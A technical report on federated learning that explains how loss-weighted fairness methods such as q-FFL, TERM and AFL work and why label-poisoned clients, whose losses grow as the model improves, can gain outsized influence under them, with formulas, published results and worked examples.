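# Fairness and poisoned labels in distributed learning: why weighting clients by their loss can reward an attacker

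## Clients, losses and two reasons for a large loss

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or anything else that cannot or will not share its data. Each client uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, whose data could improve speech recognition or photo selection but is often too private or too bulky to upload. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which lenders each see only some of the borrowers and cannot pool their records because of data-protection rules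 and commercial secrecy. Distributed learning is the broader term, but the literature on fairness and attacks uses the two almost interchangeably.

### One round of training

The model's parameters are a long list of numbers, written $w$. Client $i$ holds labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The client's local loss $f_i(w)$ is the average error of the current model on those examples. For classification, the usual error is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A probability of 1 gives an error of 0, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. The gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

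Training proceeds in rounds. In its simplest form, round $t$ runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current model $w^t$ to the $n$ clients.
2. Each client computes its local loss and its gradient at $w^t$.
3. Each client sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the gradients and takes a step of size $\alpha$ against the average:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f_i(w^t).$$

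The aggregation rule is how the server combines what the clients send, and here it is a plain mean. The mean of the clients' gradients is the gradient of their average loss, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(w)$, so repeating the round reduces that loss.

Working systems differ from this scheme. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the method of McMahan and colleagues, each client trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the altered model, and the server averages the models. Often only a random sample of clients takes part in a round, and the average may weight clients by how many examples they hold. In all these variants, the server receives only vectors of numbers and, in some methods, the value of the loss. It never receives an example or a label, so anything it infers about a client must come from those numbers. The rest of this report depends on that limit.

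### Why a good average can leave some clients behind

Differences between clients' data are called heterogeneity. For example, one phone may hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly photographs of receipts. Experimenters simulate this by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. The split can be mild, with each client getting a somewhat different mixture of classes, or extreme, with some clients getting only spam and the rest only legitimate mail.

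With heterogeneous data, a change to the model that helps most clients can hurt a few, even if the average loss falls. Suppose that one step lowers the loss of nine clients by 0.1 each and raises the loss of a tenth by 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.04, so a server that minimises the average takes the step. *CRAFT* (2026) expresses this in terms of gradients. To a first approximation, a step of size $\alpha$ against the average gradient $g$ changes client $i$'s loss by $-\alpha\langle\nabla f_i(w), g\rangle$. The angle brackets are the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. A client whose gradient has a negative inner product with the average is in conflict with it, and its loss goes up. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) adds that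 the model is biased towards clients with a lot of data or, if every client counts equally, towards the most common sort of client.

The shared model can be much less accurate for some clients than for others even when nobody is attacking. In *FairMean*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) used FedAvg to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, which they split very unevenly among ten clients. Average test accuracy was 71.5%, but the worst-served client got 54.6%, about 17 points lower, although every client was honest and every label was correct. Fairness research is meant to reduce gaps of this kind. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing that they split less unevenly, the average was 86.9% and the worst-served client got 79.4%. The smaller gap cannot be attributed to milder heterogeneity alone, because the two experiments also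 differ in dataset and model.

### What fairness means here

Under the definition of client-level fairness that Li and colleagues gave in 2019, one model is fairer than another if its test accuracy is more uniform across clients. They do not require identical accuracy, which would make little sense when some clients have harder data than others.

The usual measure is accuracy variance. If $a_i$ is the test accuracy on client $i$ and $\bar a$ the average over clients, it is

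$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2,$$

and lower means fairer. For FedAvg on CIFAR-10 in the experiment above it was 40.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. Variance has an obvious weakness: a model that is right 10% of the time for everyone has a variance of zero. *CRAFT* therefore treats decent mean accuracy as a prerequisite and compares spread only between models whose means are similar.

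The second common measure is worst-client accuracy, the accuracy on the client the model serves worst. A single client's accuracy is a noisy measure in large networks, and *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients. Variance and worst-client accuracy need not change together. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a fairness-aware objective called q-FFL raised worst-client accuracy from 54.6% to 57.2%, while the variance hardly changed (40.9 to 40.5) and average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much average accuracy one is willing to give up for the worst-served client, so judging it requires all three numbers.

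Fairness between demographic groups, such as equal loan-approval rates for men and women, is a different property because it compares groups defined by a sensitive attribute, not the clients that hold their data. Trivedi and colleagues call attacks on this property fairness poisoning. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) report that a single malicious client can increase bias between groups by up to 90%, mostly without a visible loss of accuracy.

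### Wrong labels, and stronger attacks

A regular client has uncorrupted data and follows the protocol. A poisoned client also follows the protocol, but some or all of its labels are wrong. In the definition that Zheng and colleagues use, label poisoning changes any subset of a client's labels and leaves everything else, including the photographs, unchanged. The client still computes its loss and gradient as instructed, but against the wrong labels. The definition does not depend on intent, so it covers both a saboteur and a hospital whose records system has swapped two diagnostic codes.

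Experiments mostly poison labels in one of two ways. A random flip replaces a label with an incorrect class chosen uniformly at random. A pairwise flip follows a fixed rule, which for ten classes numbered 0 to 9 usually changes class $c$ to class $9-c$. In CIFAR-10's numbering, this relabels every cat (3) as a frog (6) and every frog as a cat, and since 9 is odd, no class maps to itself. Random flips spread a client's errors over all the wrong classes, whereas pairwise flips train the model on a consistent but false rule.

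Label poisoning assumes a relatively weak attacker. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, test it alongside two attacks that require control over what a client transmits. Malicious clients either send random noise instead of their updates or scale up a harmful update until it dominates the average, which is called model replacement. The strongest attacker is the Byzantine client, which can send the server any message. Sun and colleagues also let Byzantine clients coordinate, and assume only that they make up fewer than half of the clients in a round.

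The difference in power has a mathematical form. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with cross-entropy loss, relabelling a fraction $\rho$ of a client's examples shifts its gradient by a distance of at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a bound on how strongly the model's raw outputs respond to a change in its parameters. A Byzantine client has no such ceiling, since it can send a vector of any length in any direction.

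The damage an attack does depends only loosely on the attacker's power. In the *Ditto* experiments on Fashion-MNIST, plain averaging reached 91.1% accuracy on honest clients without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious, it reached 89.7% under label poisoning, 90.0% under random noise and 55.1% under model replacement. Label poisoning did more damage in Zheng and colleagues' very uneven CIFAR-10 split, where randomly flipping labels on two of the ten clients cut plain FedAvg's average accuracy on the regular clients from 71.5% to 60.6%. The networks, models and datasets differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither shows how harmful label poisoning is in general.

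A defence against Byzantine clients, the strongest attackers, may in practice fail against label poisoning, the weakest, even though label poisoning is a special case of Byzantine behaviour. Many Byzantine defences look for updates that stand out. A poisoned client computes its gradient honestly, so its update may not stand out much among clients whose data already differ.

### Whose accuracy counts under attack

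When some clients are poisoned, "uniform performance across clients" needs a qualification about which clients are included. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on each of eight regular clients but scores 10% on each of two poisoned clients because it is marked against false labels. The variance in accuracy is 784 over all ten clients and zero over the eight regular ones. The only way to reduce the variance over all ten without making the regular clients worse off is to make the model agree with the false labels, which is what an attacker would want.

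Researchers therefore measure fairness over regular clients only. Li and colleagues do this in *Ditto*, as do Zheng and colleagues, who also score the regular clients against clean test labels. Experimenters can do this because they know which clients they poisoned. The server in a real deployment has no record of which clients are poisoned, so it cannot compute or directly optimise the measure researchers use to judge its method.

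### One number, two causes

The server can obtain each client's local loss, and the natural way to help badly served clients is to give those with large losses more influence. A regular client with a large loss under the current model is disadvantaged, and extra influence is the remedy. However, a poisoned client can have an equally large loss.

A client's loss alone doesn't show whether the model should learn more from its data or whether its labels are wrong. Suppose two clients each hold one photograph. The first has a correctly labelled picture of a rare breed of dog, and the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 because it was trained on few similar pictures. The second has an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "frog", and the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.1 because it recognises the cat. The loss is 2.3 in both cases. Giving the first client more influence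 would help the model learn the rare breed, but giving the second more influence would make the model worse by training it on a wrong label.

Defending against attackers can also make a model worse. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* describes drug companies that jointly train a model to predict interactions between molecules, each using its own private data. One company might attack the training so that the model does badly on its competitors' drugs. If the group guards against this by discarding contributions that look unusual, it may lose the data on rare drug interactions, where a patient has most to gain from a good prediction.

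Li and colleagues argued in *Ditto*, which appeared in December 2020 and at a conference the following year, that fairness and robustness to poisoning are competing constraints on a single shared model when clients' data are heterogeneous. They credited earlier work with finding related tensions, though for other notions of fairness or robustness or for training in one place. In 2023 Zhou, Xu and colleagues argued in *H-nobs* that the two goals are hard to combine because unfairness arises from differences in clients' data, while most defences against Byzantine clients assume that the data do not differ. They pointed out that a server that discards suspicious gradients cannot tell whether an attacker sent them or whether they are large because a fairness objective has given more weight to a client the model serves poorly.

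In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues narrowed the question to clients that obey every rule but have wrong labels. The attacker then needs no special powers, because the fairness mechanism itself amplifies those clients' updates. A month later, Sun and colleagues considered the case in which clients apply the fairness weighting before sending their updates. The server then receives only the product of weight and gradient, so the same large vector could come from a neglected client with a high loss or from a malicious client that has multiplied its update.

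## How fair training turns a client's loss into influence

Most fair methods keep the round of training described above and change how much each client's gradient counts. The simplest way to do so is to transform each loss before averaging. Suppose the server minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(f_i(w)\big)$$

for some increasing function $\phi$. By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective is

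$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi'\big(f_i(w)\big)\,\nabla f_i(w).$$

The slope $\phi'(f_i)$ is the client's loss weight, the number that multiplies its gradient. If $\phi$ is a straight line, all clients have the same weight and the method is ordinary averaging. If $\phi$ curves upwards, the weight rises with the loss. A client's weight share, its fraction of the total influence, is its loss weight divided by the sum of all clients' loss weights. The loss weight and weight share both change from round to round because the losses change as the model does.

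### Training for the worst mixture

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, were worried that the clients who take part in training may not represent the people who will use the model. Whether a phone takes part can depend on whether it is charging or online. In their example, training relies heavily on expensive phones popular with software engineers, and the resulting model suits the general public badly. Since nobody knows the right mixture of clients in advance, they minimise the loss on the worst possible mixture:

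$$\min_w \max_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i f_i(w),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

For a fixed model, the sum is a weighted average of the losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the client with the largest loss. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) therefore minimises the largest loss of any client.

AFL shifts weight toward clients with higher losses gradually. Each round, the model takes a step against the $\lambda$-weighted gradient, and each $\lambda_i$ rises in proportion to the client's loss $f_i$, which is the derivative of the weighted sum of losses with respect to $\lambda_i$. The algorithm then moves the weights to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose two clients start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 2 and 1, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. The step gives 0.7 and 0.6, and the correction subtracts 0.15 from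 each, leaving 0.55 and 0.45. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the first client would have all the weight. Normally its loss falls as its influence grows, which slows the shift. A client's weight depends on its past losses as well as its current one.

Putting nearly all the weight on one client is risky even if its labels are correct, because the model then learns almost entirely from that client's examples, which may be few. The error bound that Mohri and colleagues prove gets worse as the weights move away from the clients' shares of the data, so they subtract a penalty for that distance from the quantity that $\lambda$ maximises. When there are many clients, they suggest grouping them into "domains", for example by native language, rather than treating each client as a separate unit. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) pools clients for the same reason,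 since a single device typically has only a few hundred examples. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still uses the idea of an unknown mixture.

### Powers and exponentials

Li and colleagues found AFL too rigid because it considers only the worst client. Their alternative, q-FFL, adapts a rule for sharing capacity in wireless networks and has an adjustable setting, $q\ge 0$. With equal weight for every client before any adjustment for loss, it minimises

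$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_i(w)^{q+1}}{q+1},$$

so the loss weight is $f_i^{\,q}$. At $q=0$ every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary averaging. At $q=1$ a client with twice the loss gets twice the weight, and at $q=5$ it gets 32 times the weight. As $q$ goes to infinity, the share of the worst client approaches 1 and q-FFL becomes AFL. Only the ratios between losses matter for the shares: if every loss doubles, the shares stay the same.

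Raising losses to a power also makes the objective more sharply curved, so a step size that suits $q=0$ may overshoot at a larger $q$. Li and colleagues correct for this by having the server update the model as

$$w^{t+1}=w^t-\frac{\sum_i f_i^{\,q}\,\nabla f_i}{\sum_i h_i},\qquad h_i=L f_i^{\,q}+q f_i^{\,q-1}\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2,$$

where $1/L$ is the step size that worked at $q=0$. Without the second term of $h_i$, this would be a step of size $1/L$ against an average of the gradients weighted by the clients' weight shares. A client with a huge loss therefore turns the step towards its own gradient without making the step longer in proportion to its weight. The second term shortens the step further when gradients are large.

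*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) used an exponential instead of a power, and Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, extended the theory. They first define the method, TERM, for individual examples, but it also works on groups of examples, and a group can be a client. For clients of equal size, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{t f_i(w)}\right),$$

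and its gradient is an average of the clients' gradients with weight shares

$$\frac{e^{t f_i}}{\sum_j e^{t f_j}}.$$

Here a client's relative weight depends on the differences between losses rather than their ratios. One extra unit of loss multiplies a client's weight by $e^t$, whether its loss goes from 0.5 to 1.5 or from 5 to 6. At $t=0$ the objective is the average loss. For small $t$ it is approximately the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the losses, which is why a positive $t$ favours uniform performance. As $t$ goes to infinity, the objective approaches the largest loss, as in AFL.

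A negative $t$ gives the largest losses the least weight, and as $t$ approaches minus infinity, only the smallest loss counts. In their experiments, Li, Beirami and colleagues used positive values for fairness and $t=-2$ for data with noisy labels.

TERM and AFL are more closely related than their formulas suggest. For positive $t$, the TERM objective equals

$$\max_{\lambda}\left\{\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(w)-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i\lambda_i\log(n\lambda_i)\right\},$$

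with the same conditions on $\lambda$ as before. This is AFL with a penalty for unequal weights. The penalty is zero when every client has weight $1/n$, and a larger $t$ makes inequality cheaper.

### Choosing clients by their loss

A server can also give high-loss clients more influence by inviting them to train more often. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, do this with a method called power-of-choice:

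1. The server draws $d$ candidate clients at random, favouring clients with more data.
2. It sends them the current model, and each candidate returns its local loss.
3. The $m$ candidates with the largest losses train the model, and the server averages their results equally.

The loss weight is now 1 for the selected clients and 0 for everyone else. If $d=m$, every candidate is selected and the losses have no effect. If $d$ is the total number of clients, the $m$ clients with the highest losses train in each round.

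Power-of-choice favours clients with large losses to speed up training, since these clients have the most room to improve. Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error with two parts. The first shrinks with the number of rounds, and can shrink faster when selection favours high-loss clients. The second does not shrink with more rounds. It is zero for random selection but can be positive for selection by loss, and it grows with the heterogeneity of the clients' data. The method may therefore converge to a model that does not minimise the average loss. The proof assumes strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which rules out most neural networks. In experiments, power-of-choice trained up to three times faster than random selection and reached 10% higher test accuracy.

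### How quickly the weights grow

Suppose nine clients have a loss of 0.5 and a tenth has a loss of 2, which then rises to 4. The table shows the tenth client's share of the weight under each method. The AFL values apply when there is no penalty and the weights have had time to adjust. The power-of-choice values apply when the server considers all ten clients and selects the two with the highest loss.

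| Method | Loss weight at loss $f$ | Share at loss 2 | Share at loss 4 | Upper limit on loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | $f$ | 31% | 47% | none |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | $f^5$ | 99.1% | over 99.9% | none |
| TERM, $t=1$ | proportional to $e^{f}$ | 33% | 79% | none before normalising |
| TERM, $t=5$ | proportional to $e^{5f}$ | 99.5% | over 99.9% | none before normalising |
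| AFL | $\lambda$ | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Power-of-choice | 0 or 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

At a loss of 2, q-FFL with $q=1$ and TERM with $t=1$ give the tenth client almost the same weight. If the loss doubles to 4, q-FFL doubles that weight, while TERM multiplies it by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Cross-entropy has no maximum, and a probability of one in ten thousand for the recorded label already gives a loss of 9.2.

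A limit on the loss weight does not by itself protect the other clients. AFL's weights never exceed 1, but one client can have a weight of 1 and therefore all the influence. Among the fair methods in the table, only power-of-choice keeps a client's share in a round well below 100% however large its loss, because it splits the influence equally among $m$ clients. But a client that just misses selection gets no influence, even if its loss is almost the same as a selected client's.

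No single value of $q$ or $t$ suits every problem, because the effect depends on how far apart the losses are. In the q-FFL experiments, Li and colleagues used values of $q$ from 0.001 to 5. For some applications of TERM, Li, Beirami and colleagues searched values of $t$ from 0.1 to 200 and chose the one that gave the fairest result without reducing average performance.

### Directions that lower every loss

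A second family of methods treats each client's loss as a separate objective and looks for a step that lowers all of them. The server must therefore find a direction $d$ for which $\langle\nabla f_i,d\rangle$ is positive for every client $i$, and the plain mean of the gradients often doesn't meet this condition.

The classical solution takes the shortest vector $d$ among all weighted averages of the clients' gradients. It satisfies $\langle\nabla f_i,d\rangle\ge\lVert d\rVert^2$ for every client $i$, because otherwise shifting a little weight to a client that violates the inequality would make $d$ shorter. If $d$ is zero, no direction lowers every loss, and helping one client further means hurting another.

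This calculation uses only the gradients, not the losses, and it can give less weight to a client with a large gradient. If two clients' gradients are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3, the shortest average gives the first client 90% of the weight and the second 10%. A small step then lowers both losses by the same amount. A badly served client with the longer gradient would therefore get less weight than the other client, whereas q-FFL and TERM would usually give it more.

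In this family of methods, according to Zheng and colleagues, FedMGDA+ normalises the clients' updates before computing the common direction, while AdaFed rescales the gradients first. If both gradients were scaled to length 1, the two clients in the example would get equal weight. Zheng and colleagues point out that normalisation gives no priority to clients with large losses. Rescaling can give them priority if the scale depends on the loss. Other methods account for unequal performance separately. FedMDFG and FedLF add fairness objectives that they adjust during training, and FairMOO alternates between reducing unfairness and lowering the losses under constraints.

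### What fair training gained on clean data

Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on datasets with two or three domains. In the Adult census data, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the domains were 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Averaged over 50 runs, AFL raised accuracy on the people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered overall accuracy from 82.1% to 80.1%. Another test used three types of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with each type as its own domain. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest type, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.3%.

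In their third test, they trained a language model on film dialogue and longer documents and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, for which lower is better. Perplexity improved from 97.0 to 86.3 on the documents but worsened from 62.5 to 78.5 on the dialogue. AFL helped the worst-served domain in all three tests, but the average got worse in two of them. These domains were large groups of examples, so the tests provide little evidence about networks with many small clients. Zhou and colleagues mention reports that AFL performs well only when there are few devices.

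Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on four datasets divided among larger numbers of simulated devices: synthetic data, vehicle sensor readings, tweets labelled by sentiment, and lines from Shakespeare's plays. They averaged the results over five random shuffles of each dataset. The table gives the value for ordinary training ($q=0$) first, then the value for q-FFL.

| Dataset and $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst tenth of devices | Accuracy variance |
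|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $q=1$ | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle, $q=5$ | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 291 → 48 |
| Tweets, $q=1$ | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare, $q=0.001$ | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 82 → 54 |

The paper's headline result is that accuracy variance fell by 45% on average. Much of that comes from the vehicle data, where variance fell by 84%. The average fall over the other three datasets was about 32%. The Shakespeare result is uncertain, since the variance varied by 41 between shuffles under ordinary training and by 27 under q-FFL. Still, accuracy rose for the worst-served devices on every dataset, and average accuracy fell only on the synthetic data, by 1.8 points.

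q-FFL also did better than AFL on the worst-served group, which is the group AFL is designed to help. On the Adult data, accuracy for people with doctorates was 69.9% with ordinary training, 73.0% with AFL and 74.4% with q-FFL at the larger of two values of $q$. On the clothing data, accuracy on shirts was 66.0%, 71.4% and 74.7% respectively, but the same $q$ lowered accuracy on pullovers from 84.5% to 77.9% and on T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%. Li and colleagues used their own implementation of AFL and tuned its settings themselves. They also suspect that AFL trains more slowly because its objective has kinks where a different client becomes the worst.

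"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" compares q-FFL with a simpler remedy, sampling every device equally often regardless of how much data it holds. Equal sampling tended to give more uniform accuracy on the training data, but q-FFL gave more uniform accuracy on the test data. The paper's explanation is that fixed weights let the model overfit to devices with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a device's weight once its loss is small.

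One of the clean-data tests of TERM was not federated. Li, Beirami and colleagues compressed credit records into fewer dimensions and compared the error for people with more and less education. With $t=10$ the gap between the two groups' losses narrowed, and with $t=200$ the losses were almost identical. Training was slower at larger values of $t$.

Zheng and colleagues' test without an attack included both families. On the uneven CIFAR-10 split, FedAvg's accuracy variance was 40.9. q-FFL barely reduced it, while AdaFed lowered it to 31.8 and FedMGDA+ to 37.9. AdaFed averaged 70.9% accuracy and FedMGDA+ 70.3%, both close to FedAvg and above q-FFL. q-FFL still had the highest accuracy for the worst client, with AdaFed about one point behind at 56.2%, while FedMGDA+, at 54.4%, did no better than FedAvg. These results cover only one dataset and ten clients, and a different $q$ might have changed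 q-FFL's ranking.

### Who computes the weight

A client can compute its own loss weight if the weight depends only on its own data. In q-FFL, for example, each client can compute $f_i^{\,q}\nabla f_i$ without knowing any other client's loss. In Zhou and colleagues' method, each client sends only the gradient of its own fair objective, with the weight already multiplied in.

The original q-FFL paper is less clear about what the server receives. In the text, each device sends its loss and gradient, but in the pseudocode it sends the weighted gradient and $h_i$. A server that receives the loss and gradient can check directly whether a large weight made an update long. If it receives the weighted gradient and $h_i$ instead, it can still narrow an honest client's loss to at most two values, because $h_i$ and the length of the weighted gradient depend on only two unknowns, the loss and the length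 of the original gradient.

AFL and TERM need information from all clients, because each client's share depends on the others' losses. In AFL, whoever updates $\lambda$ must have the losses. In TERM, the server could collect the losses and compute the shares, or each client could send $e^{t f_i}$ and $e^{t f_i}\nabla f_i$, and the server could divide the sum of the second by the sum of the first. Either way, the server can recover each loss, since $t$ is known. Power-of-choice requires candidates to report their losses before the server chooses which of them will train.

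In all these arrangements, the server has to take on trust a loss that the client measures against its own labels.

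## How a wrong label becomes a large loss and then a large weight

A poisoned client can truthfully report a large loss. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2024) warned in *Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that fair methods may boost poisoning because poisoned data are rare compared with the rest of the training data. Rarity is only part of the explanation, since a model can have a small loss on a rare example if it predicts the recorded label. The loss is large when the recorded label contradicts what the model has learned from the other clients.

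### From the label to the loss

Suppose the model gives the true class of a photograph a probability of $p$. With the correct label, the loss is $-\ln p$. If someone relabels the photograph, the loss becomes $-\ln p'$, where $p'$ is the probability of the wrong class. Probabilities add up to 1, so $p'$ is at most $1-p$, and

$$-\ln p' \;\ge\; -\ln(1-p).$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. If the model assigns the true class a probability of 90%, the loss on the relabelled photograph is at least 2.3, and at 99.9% it is at least 6.9.

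When there are more than two classes, the loss depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. With ten classes and $p=0.9$, the other nine share a probability of 0.1. If the model assigns most of that 0.1 to one wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat, the loss for that label may be little more than 2.3, but a wrong label chosen at random gives a loss of at least 4.5 on average. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that always picks the class the current model considers least likely. The paper does not combine this attack with loss weights, but this relabelling maximises the loss on every example, and therefore the client's loss weight.

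*LiNC* (2026) uses the same effect to find wrong labels. Early in training, networks mostly learn the easier and cleaner patterns, so they assign a low probability to the recorded label of most mislabelled examples. The method compares each example's loss with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the expected loss if the model's probabilities were right. It treats a loss above the entropy as disagreement with the label. But a correctly labelled picture of a rare breed can also have a loss above the entropy if the model confidently predicts the wrong class.

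### The gradient has a ceiling and the weight does not

The gradient of one example's cross-entropy loss has two factors:

$$\nabla \ell = J^{\top}(\pi - e_y).$$

Here $\pi$ is the list of probabilities the model gives to the classes, and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. Their difference is the output error. The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how each of the model's raw outputs changes with each parameter. The label appears only in the output error, so relabelling a photograph cannot change $J$.

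The output error's entry for the recorded label is $\pi_y-1$, and its other entries are non-negative and add up to $1-\pi_y$. Its length is therefore between $1-\pi_y$ and $\sqrt2(1-\pi_y)$, and never more than $\sqrt2$. If $\Gamma$ bounds the size of the Jacobian, as Zheng and colleagues assume for the models that training passes through, no example has a gradient longer than $\sqrt2\,\Gamma$, whatever its label. A client's gradient is an average over its examples, so it has the same limit.

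The table shows both quantities for two classes, where relabelling simply swaps the labels.

| Probability of true class | Loss, correct label | Loss, wrong label | Output error, correct label | Output error, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.0014 | 1.41 |

As the model improves, its output error on correctly labelled examples shrinks towards zero, and their gradients shrink with it. The error on wrongly labelled examples rises towards its limit and stays there for as long as the model gives the wrong label a low probability. Wrong labels therefore gain influence late in training, even if the server gives every client the same weight.

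With equal weights, that influence is still limited. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax regression, a model with a single layer. However many labels a client changes, its gradient stays within a fixed distance of the regular clients' average gradient. This distance also stayed bounded when they trained small neural networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10. When they gave each of the ten clients a single class, the poisoned client's gradient was about as far from the average as the farthest regular client's.

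Loss weighting removes the ceiling because q-FFL's loss weight, $f_i^{\,q}$, has no upper limit. If all of a client's labels are wrong and its examples resemble the last row of the table, its loss weight is 6.9 at $q=1$, 48 at $q=2$ and about 15,700 at $q=5$. Between the second row and the last, the loss triples but the output error grows by only 11%, so nearly all of the extra influence comes from the loss weight.

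### Why the weight grows as the model improves

At the start of training, the model gives each class about the same probability. With ten classes, every client therefore has a loss of about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, and the loss weights are nearly equal at any $q$. The weights move apart only when the model begins to learn, as the regular clients' losses fall and the poisoned clients' losses rise.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, tracked this divergence in ordinary training on pooled data. They trained a network to tell sevens from nines after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the error on correctly labelled digits fell, while the error on mislabelled digits, measured against their wrong labels, rose from about 50% towards 100%. The loss on the mislabelled digits increased because the network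 was learning to recognise their true classes.

They explain this as a majority vote between gradients. At the start, the combined gradient of the mislabelled digits points almost exactly opposite to that of the correctly labelled ones, but it is shorter because there are fewer mislabelled digits. It therefore shortens the training step but barely changes its direction. Assuming the two gradients stay opposed and the one from correct labels stays longer, they prove that every sufficiently small step lowers the loss on correct labels and raises it on wrong ones. They also prove that, in very wide networks, the majority's advantage keeps shrinking. In the experiment, the gradient from correct labels went from 1.5 times as long as the other to about the same length, and the network then began to learn the wrong labels.

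Plain averaging over equally large clients gives the same gradient as pooling their data, so this analysis carries over to a federated network with equal weights. The analysis depends on regular clients holding a majority of the weight, and fair weighting weakens that majority. Suppose a fifth of the clients are poisoned and the losses are equal within each group. The poisoned clients have half of the total weight once their loss is $4^{1/q}$ times that of the regular clients, which is four times at $q=1$, twice at $q=2$ and only 1.3 times at $q=5$. In the two-class table above, the loss ratio is already about 22 when the model is 90% sure of the correct class.

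A disadvantaged client normally loses its extra weight as the model learns from its examples. The model can often learn them without becoming much worse for the others, because the examples are unfamiliar but correctly labelled. A poisoned client's labels contradict other clients' labels on similar examples, so its loss stays high unless the model becomes worse for those clients or memorises the poisoned examples separately.

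### Worked example A: who gets the extra weight

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Ten clients take part in a round. Seven regular clients have a loss of 0.4 each, one disadvantaged client has 1.2, and two poisoned clients have 2.4 each. The last column shows what the disadvantaged client's share would be if the two poisoned clients were regular clients with a loss of 0.4.

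| Method | Seven regular clients | Disadvantaged client | Two poisoned clients | Disadvantaged client, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean ($q=0$) | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 31.8% | 13.6% | 54.5% | 25% |
| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 8.0% | 10.2% | 81.8% | 50% |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | under 0.1% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| TERM, $t=1$ | 29.2% | 9.3% | 61.6% | 19.8% |

At $q=1$, the weights equal the losses. They add up to 8.8, of which the poisoned pair contributes 4.8 and the disadvantaged client 1.2.

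A larger $q$ always gives the disadvantaged client more influence when there is no poisoning. With two poisoned clients, its share peaks at 13.6% when $q$ is just below 1, then falls. At $q=2$ its share is roughly the same as under plain averaging, and TERM at $t=1$ gives it slightly less. AFL would eventually give the poisoned pair all the weight, and power-of-choice would select that pair if it selected two of the ten clients.

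The disadvantaged client still gets three times the weight of an ordinary regular client at $q=1$ and nine times at $q=2$. The method keeps the intended order among the regular clients, but their combined share of the weight at $q=2$ is only 18%.

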